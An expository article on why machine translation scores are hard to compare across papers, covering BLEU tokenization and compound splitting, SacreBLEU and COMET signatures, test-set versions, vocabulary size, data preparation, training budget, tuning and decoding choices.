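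The Transformer's scores mattered most, because so many later papers compared themselves with them. Google had released a script called get_ende_bleu.sh with its translation code. In *Deprecation notice for get_ende_bleu.sh* (2020), a developer posting as kpu asked Google to mark it as harmful because it spread a non-standard way of computing BLEU. Martin Popel, who helps maintain SacreBLEU, agreed and added that the script alone wasn't enough to reproduce the published scores. With help from Łukasz Kaiser, one of the Transformer's designers, he had found that he also needed to edit the reference by hand, turning its typographic quotation marks into plain ones. He listed these scores on newstest2014:

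| Scoring | BLEU |
|---|---|
| SacreBLEU with standard settings | 27.52 |
| SacreBLEU with "international" tokenization | 28.33 |
| The same, ignoring case | 28.85 |
| Google's script with the edited reference | 29.02 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 1.5 points, more than the rise in the record from the Transformer's 28.4 to DynamicConv's 29.7. Someone who scored a new system with SacreBLEU and compared it with the 28.4 in the Transformer paper would put the new system at a disadvantage, and someone who used Google's script against a rival's SacreBLEU score would give their own system an advantage. kpu rejected using the script even for comparisons with older work, because most older papers don't say which script they used and several were in circulation. Texar, a toolkit for text generation, includes another BLEU program. According to its documentation, this program was used to evaluate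 the Transformer and usually gives slightly higher scores.

Much of the difference comes from compound splitting. In 2018 a user of fairseq, Facebook's open-source toolkit for training translation networks, could not reproduce the smaller Transformer's score of 27.3. Lightrun's *How to reproduce the result of WMT14 en-de on transformer BASE model?* preserves the discussion. After about 250,000 training steps, the user's network scored 26.39. Myle Ott, who led the 2018 paper that had set the record of 29.3, replied that the last step was to split compound words, which he called "somewhat hacky", and that he preferred to report detokenized BLEU. With his script the user reported 27.70, above the published score. The two results may come from different checkpoints, so the script may not account for all of the 1.3-point gain. But the reference had also grown from 63,078 to 64,496 tokens, which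 is about 700 split hyphens in roughly 3,000 sentences if each hyphen adds two tokens.

NeurST's *Neural Machine Translation*, the guide to another translation toolkit, offers a cleaner comparison because it lists tokenized and detokenized scores for the same eight Transformers. The tokenized scores are all 0.6 or 0.7 higher on newstest2014, but only 0.2 or 0.3 higher on newstest2013. The scoring method hardly affects which of these eight similar networks scores highest, so a table that uses either method throughout is informative. Mixing the two methods in one table, however, can create or hide a gain of half a point. A fixed correction would not solve this, because one estimated on newstest2013 would be too small for newstest2014.

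The NeurST guide also suggests that when a paper reports a score above 29 for an ordinary large Transformer, its authors may have split compounds twice. An option of the Moses tokenizer turns "12-year-old" into five tokens, with a marked hyphen between the words. The compound-splitting script then breaks each marked hyphen into three tokens, which makes nine in total. A correct translation of this word provides one matching token if the word is left whole, 14 matching sequences of one to four tokens if it is split once, and 30 if it is split twice. Twelve of those 30 contain only hyphens and symbols that the scripts inserted.

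Some groups publish BLEU scores computed in more than one way. Ott and colleagues scored their record-setting system with both multi-bleu.perl and SacreBLEU. *Add code for "Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions"*, Ott's release of the DynamicConv code in fairseq, includes one script for compound-split BLEU and another for SacreBLEU. When a paper reports both scores, later authors can compare their results with the one computed the same way as their own.

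### Two versions of newstest2014

Authors who use the same tokenizer may still score different sentences. Post reports that the organizers of the 2014 evaluation found problems in the English–German test set and removed about 10 percent of it, leaving 2,737 sentences. After the evaluation, they corrected the problems and released a version with 3,004. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) counts 3,003 sentence pairs in the German-to-English test set, which is close enough to 3,004 to identify it as the corrected version.

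In SacreBLEU, "wmt14" selects the short version of the test set, which the official evaluation used, and "wmt14/full" selects the long one. Researchers need the latter to match papers that used the full set. Post lists the two versions among the causes of variation between papers but did not measure their effect. The roughly 270 extra sentences could raise or lower a system's score, depending on how hard they are for that system. Only the most popular language pair in the 2014 evaluation has this problem.

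### Lowercased scoring on IWSLT14

On IWSLT14, researchers usually score German-to-English translations as tokenized, lowercased text. For example, fairseq's data preparation script, *prepare-iwslt14.sh*, runs the Moses tokenizer on the training, validation and test sentences and lowercases them in both languages, so the references have the same form as the training data. A network trained on this data can't produce capital letters because the data contains none. A case-sensitive comparison with the original subtitles would therefore penalize it for every name and every start of a sentence.

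According to a comment in the script, it was adapted from *prepareData.sh*, which already lowercased the text. *Data Pre-processing for Neural Machine Translation*, which comes from the code for a later paper, reuses fairseq's recipe. In the forum thread *Reproduce the result of IWSLT 14 DE-EN*, a user of OpenNMT, a different toolkit, also lowercased the data while trying to match a published BLEU score of 30.33.

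Lowercasing probably adds about one BLEU point. Post's German-to-English scores rose by 1.2 or 1.3 when he ignored case, although he was scoring news text. Lowercasing doesn't affect comparisons between papers that both used the fairseq script. So many papers use it that scores on IWSLT14 may be easier to compare than those on WMT14. But the IWSLT14 scores are misleading when compared with results from other test sets of TED talks or with case-sensitive SacreBLEU scores. When SacreBLEU was released, it could supply the references for the 2017 workshop but not for IWSLT14, so authors had to prepare the 2014 references themselves.

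### What SacreBLEU fixes

Post's solution was to stop researchers from handling the reference. SacreBLEU downloads the test set, gives the user the source sentences to translate, and manages the references internally. The user returns detokenized translations. The program then splits the translations and references into tokens by the same rules and produces the same score as the official WMT script.

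The idea had a precedent in parsing, where programs work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Parsing researchers also faced small scoring decisions, such as whether to count punctuation, and settled them in one shared program and settings file. Post credits this with almost thirty years of comparable scores. He chose the WMT rules for translation because WMT already supplied many of the test sets, and did not argue that these rules split text better than others.

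A typical SacreBLEU signature is `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`, and its six fields have these meanings:

| Field | Meaning | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| `nrefs:1` | One reference translation per sentence | A second reference raised one English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25 |
| `case:mixed` | Capital and small letters count as different | Ignoring case often adds a point or more |
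| `eff:no` | All four sequence lengths count, even those without a match | Matters mainly for scoring single sentences |
| `tok:13a` | The tokenization rules of the official WMT script | One set of Japanese translations scored 2.1 with these rules and 14.5 with a Japanese tokenizer |
| `smooth:exp` | The method for replacing a count of zero | Seldom matters on a full test set |
| `version:2.0.0` | The version of SacreBLEU | Lets others run the same code |

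An older SacreBLEU signature in Post's paper also recorded the language pair and test set. The current one omits both, so the 2,737-sentence and 3,004-sentence versions of newstest2014 can produce identical signatures. A paper on WMT14 should therefore state separately which version it used.

The SacreBLEU signature records only the program's settings. Users who supply their own reference file are supposed to make sure it contains ordinary text, but the signature does not show whether someone lowercased or tokenized it beforehand. Marie and colleagues used SacreBLEU for all their Volctrans scores, which ranged from 36.6 to 39.5. A paper that names SacreBLEU without describing its reference file may be reporting any of these scores.

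Authors also leave signatures out, sometimes because their code doesn't print them. An evaluation script that Huawei (2022) published for an English-to-German network runs SacreBLEU with international tokenization, ignores case, and prints only the score. An author can accurately label that score SacreBLEU without reporting either setting. In Popel's figures, the same two settings added 1.33 points to the standard score.

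A signature also doesn't help when the other score in a comparison comes from a different tool. SacreBLEU can't make already published scores comparable. In Post's comic-strip poster, *A call (and proposal) for clarity in reporting BLEU scores*, the SacreBLEU character is asked whether it makes scores comparable and answers, "Well, not past ones". Older scripts also remained in use. Marie and colleagues found that authors often still used multi-bleu.perl, although since October 2017 it has displayed a warning that its scores depend on a tokenizer "unlikely to be reproducible from your paper".

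In the discussion of Google's script, Popel recommended that authors publish their translations of the test set along with the score, so that others can rescore them. For some WMT evaluations, SacreBLEU can already download the translations that teams submitted. Published translations and matching signatures don't show how a system was trained, and two systems scored in exactly the same way may have been trained on different data.

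### The same problem in COMET

Replacing BLEU with a neural metric avoids disagreements over how to handle hyphens but introduces new settings that researchers can get wrong. COMET takes the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference as input, and predicts a human rating, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction depends on the software and on the data used to train the metric.

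Zouhar and colleagues found that outdated software can raise a score as well as lower it. The old version that lowered one system's English-to-German score raised the same system's English-to-Chinese score from 0.862 to 0.911. In the other two directions they tested, from German and Chinese into English, scores differed by less than 0.01 between versions. A user could run the outdated version without noticing, because the usual command for installing the latest version installs the outdated one on a computer with Python 3.7, which newer releases no longer support.

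The precision of the arithmetic can also affect COMET scores. Reducing it from 32 to 16 bits left the average scores unchanged to three decimal places and saved time on a graphics processor. Reducing it to 8 bits raised the English-to-Chinese average from 0.842 to 0.881, so an author who did this to save time would report higher scores for the same translations. COMET also became much less reliable at 8 bits, putting 61 percent of system pairs in the same order as human judges, down from 93 percent at full precision.

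COMET scores also depend on the range of human scores in the training data. Zouhar and colleagues trained one version without the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-German examples. This raised the average score for the same English-to-German translations from 0.770 to 0.790, while the English-to-Chinese average stayed at 0.770. They conclude that COMET scores aren't comparable across language pairs and advise against relying on an average over many pairs. Authors can also report how many pairs each system wins.

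The sacreCOMET tool prints a signature that records the Python version, COMET version, numerical precision and model name, for example `Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|unite-mup`. This would expose an outdated installation or a score computed at 8-bit precision, but it doesn't make scores for different languages comparable.

Tokenization also matters for COMET, because its network splits text into subword pieces before processing it. In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, Salvin and Hingmire (2026) tested whether a score changes when the same words appear in a different alphabet. They took human-scored translations of English sentences into five Indian languages and converted the translations and references into Latin letters. The score of one Malayalam translation in which annotators had found no errors fell from 94.4 to 56.2 out of 100. Average scores fell by 15.1 points for Gujarati,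 14.0 for Malayalam, 7.2 for Tamil and 3.4 for Hindi, and rose by 1.0 for Marathi.

Few researchers evaluate romanized Malayalam, and automatic conversion introduces some spelling errors. Comparing languages in their own scripts is more relevant. Gujarati and Hindi are related, but their average scores differed by 13.95 points in their native scripts. The difference was 2.29 points when both were in Latin letters, so the writing system appears to account for most of the gap. Salvin and Hingmire blame the tokenizer, which breaks Indian words into many short pieces that each carry little information.

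They propose a correction that maps the scores for each combination of language and script onto a common distribution. When they pooled all five languages, it raised COMET's correlation with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.399. The correction preserves the order of translations within each language, so it can't fix cases where COMET ranks two translations of the same sentence wrongly. They recommend publishing the corrected score with the tokenizer's name and measures of how finely it splits each language and how much information the pieces carry. They tested one COMET model on five Indian languages, although other COMET models use the same tokenizer.

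## Differences in training data, preprocessing and vocabulary

Two systems scored with the same tool may still have been trained on different text. Before training, each team picks its sentence pairs, drops some of them, decides how to treat capital letters and builds a subword vocabulary. If a team introduces a new method and also changes one of these, its BLEU gain could come from the method, from the data, or only from the two in combination, and a single pair of scores isn't enough to tell which. The 38.5 percent of recent papers that compared systems with differing data had this problem.

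### One network, seven versions of the data

To measure how much routine data preparation matters, Marie and colleagues trained Transformers on the parallel data of the 2020 WMT evaluation with identical settings, including the random seed, and varied only how they prepared the data. One common step removes every sentence pair in which either sentence exceeds a maximum length, counted here in subword pieces. This makes training more efficient, and papers rarely mention it. A second step, truecasing, gives each word its usual capitalization, so "The" at the start of a sentence becomes "the" while "Berlin" keeps its capital. A third uses language-identification software to discard text in the wrong language.

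| Maximum length | Truecasing | Other change | English to German | Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | yes | none | 30.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 | yes | none | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| 80 | yes | none | 29.8 | 20.0 |
| 60 | yes | none | 26.6 | 18.5 |
| 120 | no | none | 31.5 | 21.1 |
| 120 | yes | language filter | 30.3 | 20.7 |
| 120 | yes | one corpus removed | 30.7 | 19.6 |

With truecasing on and everything else fixed, raising the maximum training sentence length from 60 to 120 added 4.3 BLEU points for English-to-German translation. Nearly all of the gain came between 60 and 100. A limit of 60 shrinks the training set and also leaves the network without examples of long sentences, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two lowered the score.

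The other effects are smaller but still as large as many published gains. Truecasing lowered the German score by 0.6 points and the Japanese score by 0.7. The language filter lowered the German score by 0.6 but raised the Japanese one by 0.3, so no fixed correction works for both. Removing the Rapid corpus made little difference to the German score, while removing OpenSubtitles lowered the Japanese score by 0.8. Each row reports a single training run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

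If the scores of 31.5 and 30.8 had come from two different papers, the gap of 0.7 would not show that truecasing hurts, because the two systems also differ in maximum length. Here the other rows show that truecasing accounts for 0.6 of the gap and length for 0.1, but a table of copied scores has no rows that separate the two effects.

### What the benchmark names leave open

Papers that report results on "WMT14" share a test set but may use different training data. Vaswani and colleagues described their English-to-German data as the standard 2014 set. However, according to a note in the results table of Ott and colleagues, the Transformer, the two modified Transformers that followed it and their own network were all trained on the 2016 data. Only the convolutional network of Gehring and colleagues used the 2014 release. The Transformer leads that network by 3.2 BLEU points, but the two differ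 in training data as well as architecture, and the effect of the data difference is unknown. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* uses even later training data, 5.9 million sentence pairs from 2017, but this does not undermine its comparisons because it tests all its training algorithms on the same data.

IWSLT14 data also varies between papers. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich and Zhang, 2019) followed the data cleaning of Ranzato and colleagues and got 159,000 training pairs. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) cites the same cleaning but reports 153,348. *Pervasive Attention* (Elbayad, Besacier and Verbeek, 2018) also removed pairs in which one sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, and tested on 6,578 pairs instead of the usual 6,750. Wu, Fan and colleagues left that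 system out of their DynamicConv comparison because its test set was "not directly comparable", but Sennrich and Zhang listed its score of 33.8 in the same column as DynamicConv's 35.2.

### How BPE builds a vocabulary

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted byte-pair encoding from data compression. In its toy example, the training text is "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The program marks the end of each word and first merges "r" with that mark. Then it merges "l" and "o" into "lo", "lo" and "w" into "low", and "e" and the marked "r" into a word-final "er". After these four merges, it can write "lower", which is not in the training text, as "low" plus "er". Each merge adds one piece, so the vocabulary size equals the number of distinct characters plus the number of merges.

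Using few merges keeps every piece common but splits sentences into many short pieces. The network then makes more predictions per sentence, and an early mistake can disrupt later predictions. More merges shorten the sequences but fill the vocabulary with pieces that appear only a handful of times in the training data. A large vocabulary does more harm on a small benchmark because less training data means fewer examples of each piece.

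Gowda and May (2020), in *Finding the Optimal Vocabulary Size for Neural Machine Translation*, put numbers on this trade-off. They measured the average sentence length in pieces and the imbalance of the vocabulary,

D = ½ × (|p1 − 1/K| + |p2 − 1/K| + … + |pK − 1/K|),

where K is the number of pieces and p1 to pK are their shares of the training text. D is 0 when all pieces are equally common. For a vocabulary of four pieces with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.45. More merges shorten the sentences but raise D.

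They then trained Transformers on between 30,000 and 4.5 million sentence pairs, with vocabularies ranging from single characters to 64,000 pieces. For English and German, a vocabulary of 8,000 or smaller scored best on every training set except the largest. On 4.5 million German-to-English pairs, 64,000 was best. They advise using the largest vocabulary in which at least 95 percent of the pieces occur 100 or more times in the training data. They derived this rule from the experiments it explains, but other work supports the preference for small vocabularies on small data. Xu, Van Durme and Murray (2021), in *BERT, mBERT, or BiBERT?*, tried 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 output pieces on IWSLT14 and got the best scores with 8,000. Sennrich and Zhang cut the IWSLT14 training data to 100,000 English words, about 5,000 sentences. At that size, reducing the vocabulary from 14,000 pieces to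 2,000 raised BLEU from 7.2 to 12.1.

### Merges and network designs

Ding, Renduchintala and Duh (2019), in *A Call for Prudent Choice of Subword Merge Operations*, ran the most systematic test on small data. They translated between English and each of Arabic, Czech, French and German, using data from the 2016 IWSLT evaluation, with eight merge settings from 0 to 32,000. They also tried five networks, some of them Transformers and some LSTMs, an older recurrent design that processes a sentence one piece at a time. These are the German-to-English scores of two of the networks:

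| Merges | Six-layer Transformer | Two-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single characters) | 28.1 | 25.7 |
| 500 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| 1,000 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| 2,000 | 28.4 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| 8,000 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 16,000 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| 32,000 | 25.2 | 26.5 |

With 500 merges, the Transformer scores 2.7 BLEU points higher than the LSTM, but with 32,000 merges, the LSTM scores 1.3 points higher. The data, scoring tool and two networks are the same in both cases, so a paper that used only one vocabulary size could have reported either result.

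Across the eight translation directions, the six-layer Transformer's best and worst settings differed by 2.4 to 4.0 BLEU points. Its best setting was always 1,000 merges or fewer, and this held when Ding and colleagues repeated the Arabic experiments with other random seeds. The two-layer LSTM's scores varied by only 0.8 to 1.8 points, and no setting was consistently best. A six-layer LSTM's scores varied by up to 9.2 points, though Ding and colleagues suspect that this network was too large for the data.

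Researchers had mostly been choosing many more merges. Ding and colleagues collected 42 settings from research papers at the 2017 and 2018 WMT conferences. The most common range was 30,000 to 40,000, and none was below 6,000. These values are sensible for large training sets. With 2.61 million Russian–English pairs, the Transformer did best at 16,000 merges or more, and scores from 8,000 to 32,000 merges differed by at most 0.2 points. A moderate difference in vocabulary size is therefore unlikely to explain much of a gap on WMT14, which has 4.5 million pairs, but it could explain all of a gap on IWSLT14.

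Teams also choose whether to build one joint vocabulary from both languages or a separate one for each. A joint vocabulary tends to split a name the same way in both languages, which makes the name easier to copy. In the 2015 paper, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch compared two separate vocabularies of 60,000 with a joint one of 90,000. From English to German, the joint vocabulary scored 22.8 BLEU against 21.5, but its lead shrank to 0.2 when they combined eight networks. The comparison also changed the vocabulary size as well as the type. Many later papers nevertheless adopted roughly 90,000 merges.

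Ding and colleagues found no significant difference between joint and separate vocabularies. Their six-layer Transformer scored at least one BLEU point higher with a joint vocabulary in three of the eight translation directions, which would be a respectable gain in a results table. But they tried fewer sizes for the separate vocabularies, so part of that advantage may come from a more thorough search of joint vocabulary sizes.

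### Vocabularies in published comparisons

Papers that report results on the same benchmark, and often appear in the same results table, use different vocabularies. *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018) limits its WMT14 vocabulary to 32,000 entries. In *Joint Source-Target Self Attention with Locality Constraints*, Fonollosa, Casas and Costa-jussà (2019) used a joint vocabulary of 32,000 entries on WMT14 and one of nearly the same size on IWSLT14, which has about a thirtieth of the data.

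| Benchmark | Paper | Training pairs | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14, English–German | Vaswani and colleagues | 4.5 million | about 37,000, joint |
| | *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* | 4.5 million | 32,000 |
| | Ott and colleagues | 4.5 million | 32,000, joint |
| | Wu, Fan and colleagues | 4.5 million | 32,000, joint |
| | Fonollosa and colleagues | 4.5 million | 32,000, joint |
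| | Xu and colleagues | 4.5 million | 52,000, joint |
| IWSLT14, German–English | Elbayad and colleagues | 160,000 | 14,000 merges, joint in one version and separate in another |
| | Wu, Fan and colleagues | 160,000 | 10,000, joint |
| | Sennrich and Zhang | 159,000 | 30,000 merges, joint |
| | Fonollosa and colleagues | 160,000 | 31,000, joint |
| | Xu and colleagues | 160,000 | 52,000 for the input, 8,000 or 12,000 for the output |
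| | *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* | 153,348 | 10,000 merges |

Some of the differences in the table may not be real, because papers count different things. Britz and colleagues obtained about 37,000 pieces from 32,000 merges. Ott and colleagues and Wu, Fan and colleagues both report 32,000, but they set out to replicate the data of Vaswani and colleagues, so all three teams may have used the same vocabulary. A joint vocabulary also contains pieces that occur in only one of the languages. Sennrich and Zhang's 30,000 merges produced 18,870 pieces for German and 13,830 for English.

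One of the differences between IWSLT14 setups affects a state-of-the-art claim. Fonollosa and colleagues reported a record BLEU score of 35.7, half a point above DynamicConv, with a network that reads the source and the translation as one sequence and lets each word attend only to its neighbours. They used a vocabulary of 31,000, to match an earlier paper with a similar network, while DynamicConv used 10,000. Evidence from other small data sets suggests that the larger vocabulary may well have lowered their score, so the half-point lead could understate the method's benefit as easily as overstate it. Their network scored 35.3 without the restriction to neighbours, on the same data and vocabulary. This 0.4-point difference is better evidence for the restriction than the lead over DynamicConv.

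### Extra data

Adding training text usually changes a BLEU score more than adjusting the vocabulary does. *LIUM Machine Translation Systems for WMT17 News Translation Task* (2017) reports that adding back-translated text, whose source side is machine-translated, raised an English–German baseline from 23.26 to 24.94. The addition enlarged the training set from 5.6 to 9.3 million sentence pairs. From German to English, a late submission with back-translated text beat the official one by 4.5 points, but it also combined six networks instead of two, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the extra text.

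Adding training data doesn't always raise BLEU. Ott and colleagues added about 140 million filtered sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a noisy collection of web translations, to their English-to-German training data, and BLEU rose from 29.3 to 29.8. For English to French, adding 129 million pairs lowered BLEU from 43.2 to 42.1.

Pretrained components bring in extra data less visibly. Xu and colleagues first trained a language model, BiBERT, on 145 gigabytes of German text and 146 gigabytes of English. They then froze it and fed its output into an ordinary translation network, which they trained only on the benchmark's sentence pairs. Their IWSLT14 table lists their German-to-English score of 37.58 beside DynamicConv's 35.20 and a previous best of 36.88.

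Xu and colleagues also measured how much pretraining contributed. For each language model they tested, they trained a baseline with the same vocabulary but random starting values. BiBERT's baseline scored 33.52, so pretraining added 4.06 points, far more than the 0.70 by which the system beat the record. With GottBERT, a model pretrained on the same German text without the English, the score was 36.32, which would not have been a record. Multilingual BERT, pretrained on 104 languages, lowered the English-to-German score by 0.43 points. The paper's WMT14 table has no such baselines, so it doesn't show how much pretraining contributed to the system's English-to-German score of 31.26.

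Xu and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do not use back-translation, which excludes Edunov and colleagues' 35.0 BLEU on the same test set. Both approaches use large amounts of monolingual text, so this exclusion is hard to justify if the purpose is to compare systems with equal data. It makes more sense if the purpose is to compare systems that use the same translated sentence pairs.

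### When preparation is the contribution

A rule that all systems must use identical data would make it impossible to test new ways of preparing data, so the guideline of Marie and colleagues makes an exception for such methods. *Vocabulary Learning via Optimal Transport for Neural Machine Translation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, VOLT, which chooses a vocabulary without training any translation systems. On WMT14 English to German, it gained 0.5 BLEU with a vocabulary almost 70 percent smaller. It took 30 GPU hours, against 384 for a search over BPE sizes. To support a claim like this, a paper needs to keep the sentence pairs, the network and the training fixed and change only the vocabulary. Comparing the new vocabulary with a well-chosen BPE size, and not only with the usual one, also shows whether the method does more than correct a poor default.

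Separating the effects of a new network and new data preparation requires four systems: the old and the new network, each with the old and the new preparation. The German-to-English scores of Ding and colleagues show why two are not enough. Going from the LSTM with 32,000 merges to the Transformer with 500 raises the score from 26.5 to 28.6. But changing only the vocabulary lowers the original score to 25.9, and changing only the network lowers it to 25.2. Neither change helps alone, so any division of the 2.1-point gain between them would be arbitrary.

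The same scores show that requiring identical data can still favour one network. A shared vocabulary of 32,000 merges would make the comparison controlled but still favour the LSTM. Authors can address this by also choosing the best vocabulary for each network on the validation set, with the same number of attempts, and reporting both comparisons. For the rest of the preparation, the simplest remedy is for everyone to train on the same files. The WMT organizers released preprocessed data in 2019 but not in 2020, and Marie and colleagues found very few papers that used preprocessed data from earlier work.

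## Differences in training budget, tuning and decoding

Differences in batch size, learning rate, stopping point and decoding method can leave two teams several BLEU points apart even when they train the same network on the same data. None of these differences involves a new idea, but any of them can produce a gap as large as the ones that papers report as progress.

Google's Transformer code includes a single-GPU setting that keeps the smaller Transformer's 65 million weights but trains on only 2,048 tokens per step, one sixteenth of the number in the eight-GPU setting. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) reports 21.23 BLEU on newstest2014 for this version after 400,000 steps. Vaswani and colleagues had reported 27.3 for the smaller Transformer after a quarter as many steps, but their run processed about 2.5 billion tokens, against 0.8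 billion in the single-GPU run. Differences in scoring and checkpoint averaging may explain a point or two of the six-point gap, but hardly all of it.

### Batch size and training time

In *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, Popel and Bojar (2018) used about four years of GPU time to measure how training settings affect translation from English to Czech. Most of their runs used 58 million sentence pairs. On one GPU, the smaller Transformer passed 18 BLEU in 7 hours with 3,000 tokens per batch, but needed about three days with 1,500. The larger Transformer trained normally with 1,450 tokens per batch and gained almost nothing from a few hundred more, but with 1,400 its score dropped after two hours and recovered only slowly.

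Each GPU processes its own batch, so adding GPUs makes the combined batch larger. With 1,500 tokens per GPU, the larger Transformer took this long to reach 25.6 BLEU and stay above it:

| GPUs | Hours | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 600 | more than 9 billion |
| 2 | 203 | 4.6 billion |
| 6 | 56 | 2.7 billion |
| 8 | 40 | 2.7 billion |

Training on eight GPUs was about five times as fast as training on two and needed 40 percent less text. A group with one GPU could not easily have caught up by training for longer, since a network trained on one GPU had not clearly passed 25.6 BLEU after 25 days.

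Scores also keep rising long into training. On eight GPUs, the larger Transformer was still improving after a week. When Popel and Bojar trained it again on an older collection of 16 million sentence pairs, it levelled off at about 25.5 BLEU after two days. The full collection gave slightly worse scores for the first eight hours but passed 26.5 after eight days. A team that stopped within those eight hours could have concluded that the smaller collection was better.

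Many papers don't explain when or why training stopped. A common rule is to stop once the validation score no longer improves, but Popel and Bojar found that this rule gave very different training times and final scores even for runs that differed only in random seed. They published whole learning curves instead of single scores.

The training recipe of Ott and colleagues shows how faster training can lead to a higher BLEU score. They first trained several versions of the large Transformer to the same validation perplexity, 4.32, which means the network was about as uncertain of each next piece as if it were choosing among 4.32 equally likely ones. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and the BLEU scores are for newstest2013.

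| Change | Tokens per batch | Steps | Minutes on 8 GPUs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (32-bit arithmetic) | 25,000 | 192,000 | 1,429 | 26.4 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 25,000 | 193,000 | 495 | 26.7 |
| Larger batches | 402,000 | 13,700 | 447 | 26.7 |
| Doubled learning rate | 402,000 | 9,600 | 311 | 26.5 |

The changes cut training time by almost four fifths and barely affected BLEU, as expected when training stops at the same perplexity for every version. For their record on newstest2014, the team trained the network to convergence, which took more than twice as long as reaching the perplexity target. They also averaged the last 10 checkpoints, which they had not done in the speed comparison. The faster recipe therefore raised the score mainly by making it practical to train to convergence.

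### Learning rate, dropout and repeated tries

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. In the schedule that most Transformer papers use, it rises steadily during a warm-up phase and then falls with the square root of the number of steps. In the standard version of Ott and colleagues' recipe, the rate at step t was

0.0005 × min( t/4000, √(4000/t) ),

so it peaked at step 4,000 and had halved by step 16,000.

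On one GPU, Popel and Bojar got almost the same results with any value between 0.05 and 0.25 for the setting that scales the learning-rate schedule in Google's code. At 0.01 training was much slower, and at 0.30 the score fell almost to zero and stayed there. Doubling the warm-up from 16,000 to 32,000 steps made 0.30 work as well as the default of 0.20. A good network can therefore fail completely if a team trains it with a schedule suited to a different network.

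Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize the training sentences. The best rate depends on both the data and the network. Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022) tried rates from 0 to 0.5 in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*. For translation between English and German, 0.1 was best for every network they tested. For English and Romanian, which had less training data, 0.3 was best for some networks and a higher rate was best for others.

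Searching for good settings can raise scores more than a new method does. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 copies of the single-GPU Transformer with different learning rates and dropout rates, which raised the BLEU score from 21.23 to 22.30. Their own method, population-based training, reached 22.65, also with 32 copies. At regular intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of a weak copy with those of a better one, changes the settings slightly and continues training. The fair estimate of the method's benefit is its 0.35-point gain over ordinary search. A comparison with the untuned network would have shown a gain of 1.42 points, but three quarters of that came from trying more settings, perhaps including some luck from picking the best of many runs.

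### Averaging, ensembles and beam search

Popel and Bojar found that averaging eight checkpoints took about five minutes and usually added about 0.2 BLEU, though in some set-ups it added more than a point. They got slightly better results from checkpoints saved an hour apart than from checkpoints saved ten minutes apart, the spacing Vaswani and colleagues used.

Ensembles add more BLEU points but multiply the computation needed for training and translation. In *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation* (Denkowski and Neubig, 2017), combining three separately trained networks added 2.3 to 2.9 points on five data sets. In *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Helcl, Haddow and Birch, 2022), an ensemble of four large Transformers added 1.4 points.

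Beam search raises the score without any further training. The cheapest alternative, greedy decoding, keeps only the most probable next piece at each step. With a standard Transformer, Schmidt and colleagues compared it with a beam of five:

| Direction | Greedy | Beam of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 26.2 | 26.8 | 0.6 |
| German to English | 30.3 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
| English to Romanian | 23.3 | 24.0 | 0.7 |
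| Romanian to English | 32.8 | 33.4 | 0.6 |

The wider beam nearly doubled the time per sentence on an ordinary processor. The benefit isn't always this large. With Helcl and colleagues' large Transformer, beam search added only 0.3 BLEU and slightly lowered the COMET score. The best width can also depend on training. Label smoothing trains a network to leave a little probability for every piece in the vocabulary. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained this way benefited from wider beams of 16 or 20.

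The length penalty decides between short and long candidates. In the formula that Vaswani and colleagues took from Google's earlier system, the search divides the logarithm of a translation's probability by

((5 + n)/6)^α,

where n is the number of pieces. Suppose that a 10-piece candidate has a log-probability of −6.0 and a 12-piece candidate has −6.4. With α = 0 the divisor is 1, and the shorter one wins. With α = 0.6, the value that Vaswani and colleagues used, the results are −3.46 and −3.43, and the longer one wins.

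A poor choice of α can therefore lower BLEU through the brevity penalty, but changing α can't fix every length problem. Popel and Bojar found that networks trained only on sentences below a certain length never produced longer ones, whatever the value of α.

### New methods on stronger baselines

If standard techniques are worth several points, a new method may look useful only because the baseline lacks them. Denkowski and Neubig tested this with a simple recurrent network that used whole words as its vocabulary. They strengthened it in three ways:

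1. They trained it until it stopped improving, halved the maximum learning rate and restarted from the best point, and then did this once more.
2. They replaced whole words with BPE pieces.
3. They combined three separately trained networks.

Together these steps added between 3.9 and 5.6 BLEU points on the five data sets. The team then measured what each of four published methods added to the weak and to the strong baseline. The methods were dropout; lexicon bias, which favours words that an automatically built dictionary suggests; pre-translation, which gives the network an older system's translation along with the source sentence; and bootstrapping, which extracts matching phrases from the training data and adds them as extra examples.

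| Method | English to French, weak baseline | English to French, strong baseline | Czech to English, weak baseline | Czech to English, strong baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Lexicon bias | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Pre-translation | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Bootstrapping | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

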